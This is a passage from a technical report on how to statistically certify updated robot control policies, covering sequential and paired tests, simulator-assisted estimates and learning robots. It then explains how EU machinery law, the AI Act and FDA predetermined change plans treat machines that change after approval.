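| Equal shares for 52 versions | 6,944 | 6,944 |
| Shrinking shares, any number of versions | 3,688 | 10,912 |
| Shrinking shares with a reserve, handed on after each pass, if every version passes | about 4,380 | about 3,460 |

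When a version passes its test, its share of the allowed error probability carries over to later versions. A version that fails uses up its share, so this carryover halves the testing needed for the 52nd version only if the earlier versions pass.

### Showing that a version is no worse

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, answer the second question by running both versions of the policy from the same starting conditions. Let p₊ be the share of paired runs in which only the new version succeeds, and p₋ the share in which only the old one does. The change in the success rate is p₊ − p₋, so the tester needs to bound only these two shares.

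Suppose that the tester makes three comparisons, allows a loss of five points, and limits the total error to 5% over an unlimited series of updates. A standard bound that uses only the range of the scores requires 4,229 pairs per comparison, even if the two versions never disagree. In that case, Ma and Wu's bound requires only 117, because it works like the zero-failure bound, with disagreements in place of failures. Their method requires more pairs when the versions disagree more often, about 650 if they disagree on one pair in ten, equally in both directions.

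In a simple pushing simulation, a policy learned eight new tasks one after another, with 2,000 test episodes available per update. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate met the requirements but the rule adopted none that did.

| Rule for accepting updates | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tune on the new task, accept everything | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
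| Fine-tune on old and new data, accept everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Range-based test | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Ma and Wu's paired test | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

The paired test accepted no update that broke the requirements, but it also blocked much of the learning. Training on both old and new data, with no test, worked better. That result comes from a task with easy, separable skills, and an owner could not have known beforehand that this training would work better.

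The choice of reference matters over a long series of updates. If the tester compares each version only with the previous one and allows a loss of one point, 52 updates can lose 52 points. Regulators of medical software face the same problem, called "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred regularly when the approval rule had no overall limit on errors. Always comparing with the first version can also hide a loss. If a skill's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, the comparison shows a loss of only four points. Ma and Wu therefore replace the reference whenever the test shows that the newer policy is at least as good.

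### Choosing among several candidates

A training run usually produces several candidates, and releasing the one with the best score introduces a bias. If ten candidates all have a true success rate of 80% and the tester runs each 50 times, the best score will be about 88% on average. Safety tests are subject to the same bias. If ten candidates all fail slightly more often than the limit allows, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 2,995 episodes without a failure.

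The tester could divide the 5% error among the ten candidates, which takes 5,296 episodes without a failure for each. It takes far fewer episodes to choose a winner with a small test and then certify only that candidate on 2,995 new episodes. If the winner fails, testing the runner-up is another attempt and needs its own share of the 5% error.

*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a looser rule for a simulated VLA that trains on its own attempts. The best candidate replaces its parent if it does at least as well on 200 new episodes. With a poor training recipe, this rule kept average success on one set of tasks at 58.0% after six rounds, compared with 45.5% when every update was accepted. But the rule has no stated error rate. A candidate that is three percentage points worse than its parent still passes about 19% of the time if the two have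 different outcomes on a fifth of the episodes. In one run, a candidate passed with 68.0% success against its parent's 62.5%, yet the final policy did 4.8 points worse on the independent test than one trained with an unchanged recipe.

### Tests that may stop early

Sequential tests let the tester check the tally after every trial and stop early without exceeding the chosen chance of error.

In STEP, the method of Snyder and colleagues, the tester chooses an error level and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, STEP computes which tallies justify stopping. It divides the permitted error evenly among the trials. For each trial, it counts as many tallies as possible as sufficient evidence that the new policy is better, while keeping the chance of reaching one of them by luck within the error allotted so far. The table shows four of their comparisons, with a 5% error level for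 the physical robots and 1% for the simulated one.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68%, 76% | 100 | undecided |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two VLAs | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

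STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, with the greatest advantage in the hardest comparisons. But stopping early saves the most trials, compared with running a fixed number, when the difference between policies is obvious. A routine update may change the success rate by only a few points, in which case stopping early would save fewer trials.

The successor to STEP, called N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit and continuous scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running number X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

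1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look after every pair and stop when X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, a win multiplies X by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight wins without a loss are enough.

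On recorded trials of five simulated tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 episodes in total, compared with 1,280 for STEP with pass-or-fail scores and 2,000 in the original study. On physical robots, the figures were 286, 376 and 500. Much of this reduction comes from the richer scores, since an older general-purpose method did about as well with them. Partial credit also changes what the test measures, because a policy can complete more steps on average and still drop more plates.

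The same idea can test a failure limit. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 10%, in which each success multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. The evidence passes 20 after 62 successes in a row. The zero-failure test needs only 29 successes, but a single failure ends it. For a limit of 0.1%, a similar rule needs 5,993 successes if there are no failures, and about 1,385 more for each failure.

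A tester with several candidate policies may want to rank them. AnyRank, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), limits the chance that the ranking puts any pair in the wrong order. Once it has ordered a pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the allowed error to the remaining pairs, and it directs new trials to policies in pairs that are still undecided. For four policies, it needed about half as many trials as a method with fixed equal shares. It can also use simulated results to decide where to start. Wrong results increase the number of trials needed but do not invalidate the ranking. In one towel-folding study, good simulated results reduced the total only from 204 trials to 195. With seven policies, AnyRank still could not separate the top five after 5,106 trials. Even a complete ranking does not show whether the best policy is safe enough to release.

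### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be wrong about friction or lighting. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. The tester runs a few scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

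(average simulated score) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the paired scenes).

If the simulated average is 90% and real scores average eight points lower in the paired scenes, the estimate is 82%. Adding the average paired difference cancels the simulator's average error. The tester computes confidence intervals for the simulated average and the paired difference, then adds the two intervals. A poor simulator makes the paired differences vary more, which widens the interval but does not invalidate it.

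With 60 paired objects and up to 700 simulated ones, the width of the interval for one policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that width with real trials alone would have required over 25% more hardware testing, by the paper's measure of trials saved. For a fine-tuned π0, the saving was over 20%. In a third test, real and simulated scores were uncorrelated, and simulation saved no trials. The proof also requires the real and simulated scenes to come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library.

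For very low failure limits, the correction requires many real trials. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the probability that the robot fails in reality but succeeds in simulation. Showing that this probability is below 0.1% takes 2,995 paired trials without such a case, which is as many real trials as before.

The correction applies to only one policy. After fine-tuning, the robot may grip objects differently and depend on physics that the simulator gets wrong, so the tester needs new paired trials. The risk is greater if the policy was fine-tuned in the same simulator. In a separate experiment, Ma and Wu searched for actions that scored well in an inaccurate model. The model's predicted success rate was about 41 percentage points above the true rate, even when they drew new random scenes from the model for every check, so more simulated trials would not have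 revealed the error.

### When the assumptions fail

All these counts assume independent trials. If a tester runs 3,000 flawless episodes in 60 sessions of 50, but whether the dangerous fault appears depends on how someone mounted the camera before each session, the test contains only 60 independent trials and the bound is 4.9% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with the assessor's doubts about it, and shows that assuming independence is only sometimes the cautious choice. In some cases, a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few, because strongly correlated trials could all succeed together.

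The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and the policy must not have trained on them. Wang and colleagues tested a published vision-language-action (VLA) model that had been trained on a benchmark's fixed test scenes. It succeeded in 87.4% of attempts in those scenes, but in only 76.0% when the objects were in new positions. A fleet that learns from all its recorded episodes could easily train on its safety tests too.

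A robot's conditions of use can also change during a series of updates. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), earlier methods for limiting errors over many approvals work only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. That condition fails if, for example, a warehouse switches to heavier boxes in week 30.

Finally, the policy must stay frozen during the test, including any memory that changes its actions. A robot like *Dejavu*, which adds to its stored experience as it runs, has to start every trial with the same stored experience.

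### Robots that never stop learning

If a robot updates itself after every episode, no version runs long enough for a test of its own. A weaker statement is still possible. Let pᵢ be the failure probability of whatever version runs episode i. The chance of N successes in a row is at most exp(−Σpᵢ) when the versions are fixed beforehand, and a similar argument covers updates that depend on earlier results. After N flawless episodes, the average of the pᵢ is therefore below

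ln(1/b)/N

with confidence 1 − b. For b = 0.05 and N = 2,996, the average is below 0.1%.

The bound describes the versions that have already run, but a robot's owner cares about the next one. If the latest version ran only the last ten episodes, it could fail a quarter of the time without contradicting the bound.

Trakas and colleagues face the same problem with a safety filter that adjusts its own margin while a simulated robot drives. Their test can show that the risk of exceeding a margin was below a limit at some past moment. To rely on that margin later, they need a separate bound on how much the risk could have risen since, and they allow for that rise by testing against a stricter limit. For a learning policy, a limit on the policy ratio could supply this bound. Suppose that, for any two versions of the policy since monitoring began, neither gives any action more than 1.005 times the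 probability the other gives it. The risk over 100 steps can then rise by a factor of at most 1.65, so a certified limit of 0.05% would become about 0.08%.

A simpler solution is to let a copy of the policy learn in the background while the robot runs a frozen version. The tester evaluates snapshots of the copy at intervals, and the robot receives only those that pass certification.

### Data from use

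Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, can test a snapshot before it ever controls the robot. It is unrelated to the experience bank. Like Prinster and colleagues, they reweight data recorded with the current policy, in this case to estimate the cost the new policy would have incurred. The weight at each step is the product of the policy ratios up to that step. The new policy passes when an upper bound on this estimate falls below the limit. The guarantee holds even if the simulator used to train the new policy is wrong, but a bad simulator produces candidates that need more data or never pass.

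In three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each, the method kept the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy within its 10% budget. It also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. "Safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit, so some violations are allowed. The method also requires the product of policy ratios to stay below a known cap. If the product exceeds the cap, the method cuts it off and underestimates the cost, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. As with other uses of policy ratios, long episodes and large updates make the recorded data much less informative.

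An owner with many robots can also collect new trials quickly. A fleet of 96, the size of the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, could finish 2,995 three-minute episodes in about an hour and a half. The trials would take place in real working conditions, and they would be valid if all the robots ran the same frozen version and somebody reliably recorded the failures. But they would also test the new version on customers. If it fails in 1% of episodes, there is a 62% chance that at least one robot fails in the first three minutes. A cautious owner would therefore start with a few robots in places where a failure does little harm.

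## How safety law treats a machine that changes after approval

A robot that passes its tests after an update may still need a new legal assessment before anyone can use it. Product-safety law has its own certification, conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer or an outside body checks that a product meets the legal requirements. In the European Union, the manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The declaration covers the whole machine, from its wiring to its instructions, but contains no failure rate, confidence level or set of disturbances. A mathematical certificate can form part of the evidence for the declaration, but the law doesn't require one.

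### Who assesses a robot in the EU

The main law for robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its safety requirements are qualitative. For example, control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences", where appropriate to the risks, and nothing the machine is holding may fall or fly off.

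An ordinary robot arm isn't in the Regulation's listed high-risk categories, so its manufacturer can do the assessment alone. The rules are stricter for safety functions, which are protective measures whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping the arm when a person comes near is one example.

| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A task policy with no safety function, in an ordinary arm | The manufacturer |
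| A person detector or safety logic unit sold separately, without self-evolving behaviour | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body must take part |
| A self-evolving machine-learning system that ensures a safety function | A notified body must always take part |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has approved to check whether products meet legal requirements. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law they cover. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, no harmonised standards dealing with AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation.

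The last row leaves open whether a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze must have an outside assessment. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from that requirement. A frozen person detector does not change in use, but it was trained by machine learning. The question matters most for detectors built into a robot. A detector sold separately would probably need assessment by a notified body anyway, because no harmonised AI standard exists for its manufacturer to follow.

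### Machines that continue to learn

Some design requirements apply to every machine with self-evolving behaviour, even if its learned part has no safety function. Under the Regulation, the control system must keep such a machine within "its defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to settings or rules during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation. Fixed joint limits can keep an arm within its movement space, but keeping a VLA to its defined task is harder because it may attempt almost any written instruction.

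The machine must also identify the software it needs for safe operation and record changes to its installed software or configuration. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. These records would also help with mathematical certificates, because they could show which version of a policy a test result applies to. It is less clear whether they would capture changes in a robot that adapts through a growing memory while its software stays the same.

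In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone some of these rules, partly because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. But Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article from autumn 2026, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

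### When an update requires a new assessment

The European Union uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new conformity assessment. An update is one only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It takes place after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
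4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. It doesn't have to retest other machines in the same installation that the change doesn't affect. Private users who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold, because they are treated as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

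Because of the fourth condition, many updates that would invalidate a mathematical certificate don't count as substantial modifications. Suppose fine-tuning triples the rate at which an arm drops parts, but the existing fence still contains them. The update needs no new guard, so it isn't a substantial modification, even though the old bound on the failure rate no longer applies.

The second condition lets the manufacturer plan for changes in advance. The original risk assessment has to cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. These planned changes are the legal counterpart of the permitted updates U. The Regulation does not specify how precisely the manufacturer must describe them, but a plan that lets the customer fine-tune the policy without further limits would permit almost any behaviour. A risk assessment could cover that only if the safety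 measures worked with every policy.

The rules for learned safety functions leave less room for planned changes. Under one procedure, a notified body examines a specimen and issues a certificate for that type of machine, valid for up to five years. The manufacturer must then report every modification that may affect compliance and obtain additional approval, with no exception for planned ones. Under another procedure, the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system for design and testing. This might suit frequent updates better because the approval covers a process rather than one fixed design.

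### The AI Act's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, deals with planned changes more directly. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

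This rule will not apply directly to robots. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, not including Article 43. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the move as a late proposal that was disputed for a long time.

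The amending law lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but not Article 43. Manufacturers may therefore have to document planned changes without getting the AI Act's exemption for those changes. They would still have the Machinery Regulation's own exception for changes they foresaw or planned.

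The list also omits Article 25, which can require a system's original provider to help a company that has taken over responsibility for the system. This help includes technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. An integrator who uses a closed fine-tuning service would have to secure this help by contract.

The new requirements may not cover most task policies even in 2028. A machine's AI system generally counts as high-risk only if the machine needs outside assessment, which an ordinary robot arm does not.

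### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The FDA authorizes the planned changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

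Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan describes the changes, their likely impact, and the method for developing, validating and implementing them. The right-hand column shows what a similar plan for a robot arm might contain.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Described changes | Fine-tuning for new parts of up to 5 kg, with the same gripper and speed limits |
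| Protocol | Who records the demonstrations, the training settings, the number of test episodes, the number of failures that blocks a release, and how to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | Effects on the old tasks, the new task and the stopping distance, including the combined effect of many updates |

The FDA approves a procedure that ends in a test, and the manufacturer should not release a version that fails. Approval does not depend on a proof that every described change will be safe. The agency can approve the plan in advance even though the evidence for each version comes from a check made after the update.

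Two differences would matter for robots. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, but in the EU only the manufacturer would assess the plan for an ordinary robot arm. Medical manufacturers also make the planned changes themselves, while a robot's plan would often have to apply to changes made by an integrator or owner who had no part in writing it.

### What robot standards require after a software change

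Technical standards turn general legal duties into engineering requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the complete application. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many of the mobile robots in warehouses. Both set reliability requirements for safety functions such as protective stops, and refer to ISO 13849-1 for the design of the control systems that perform those functions.

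ISO 13849-1 requires engineers to analyse the impact of any change to safety-related software, repeat the affected verification and validation steps, control who can make changes, and keep a change history. If a learned policy only chooses how to perform a task, and a separate controller enforces the safety limits, fine-tuning the policy does not change the safety-related software. The policy's hazards still belong in the risk assessment for the whole application. None of these standards specifies how robust a learned task policy must be or how many episodes it must pass after an update.

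### An integrator fine-tunes an arm on site

Suppose an integrator buys an arm with a VLA, adds a gripper, a fence and a laser scanner, and sets up a cell that packs boxes. A separate safety controller with fixed logic stops the arm when someone enters through the open side of the fence. A year later, the integrator fine-tunes the policy to load metal castings.

The arm alone cannot perform a specific application, so EU law would normally treat it as partly completed machinery. The integrator who turned it into a working cell is the manufacturer of that cell, so the integrator could have planned the fine-tuning in the original risk assessment. Any fine-tuning done before the cell first went into use would have been part of making the machine.

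The arm's maker has nothing to reassess unless it supplied the update or changed the arm. The integrator has to look at more than the policy:

| Part of the cell | Changed by fine-tuning? | What the integrator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and gripper | No | Whether the castings are within the load limits |
| Policy | Yes | New hazards, such as dropped castings, and whether the old task still works safely |
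| Safety controller's software | No | That the installed version is still the assessed one |
| Safety controller's settings | No, but they may now be wrong | Stopping time with the heavier load, and the size of the protected area |
| Scanner | No | Whether stacked castings block its view |

The settings can become unsafe even if nobody changes them. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such scanners, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the castings lengthen the arm's stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the scanner must detect the person 0.32 metres further away.

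If the original risk assessment covered castings of this weight, or if the existing safeguards are sufficient, the update is not a substantial modification. Separate EU rules on work equipment can still require the employer to have the cell inspected after modifications that could endanger safety. But if the integrator had not planned for castings, and their sharp edges require closing the open side with a gate wired into the safety controller, the update is probably a substantial modification, in which case the cell needs a new conformity assessment.

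If a closed service trained the new policy, the duty would most likely fall on the integrator, because the integrator supplied the data and installed the result. The Regulation does not address this division of work.

### Evidence for a change approved in advance

For the hazard of a person walking into the cell, the integrator could approve almost any change to the policy in advance, because the safety controller stops the arm whatever the policy does. The evidence would be the controller's own validation and a stopping test with the heaviest permitted load. The same reasoning applies to a safety filter whose assumptions somebody has checked. The plan would have to limit the load and speed, but not the policy's parameters.

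The risk of dropped castings needs different evidence, because the policy determines the grip and the scanner doesn't prevent drops. The plan could require a new statistical test of every version. A safe parameter region could in principle replace these tests, but nobody has computed one for a policy of this size.

The Regulation sets no acceptable drop rate, so the integrator would have to justify one. At one casting every ten seconds, even a limit of 0.1% would allow nearly three drops in an eight-hour shift. The European Union requires manufacturers to remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A gripper that holds the casting without power, or a barrier that keeps people out from under the arm, would therefore be a better basis for advance approval than a low measured drop rate.
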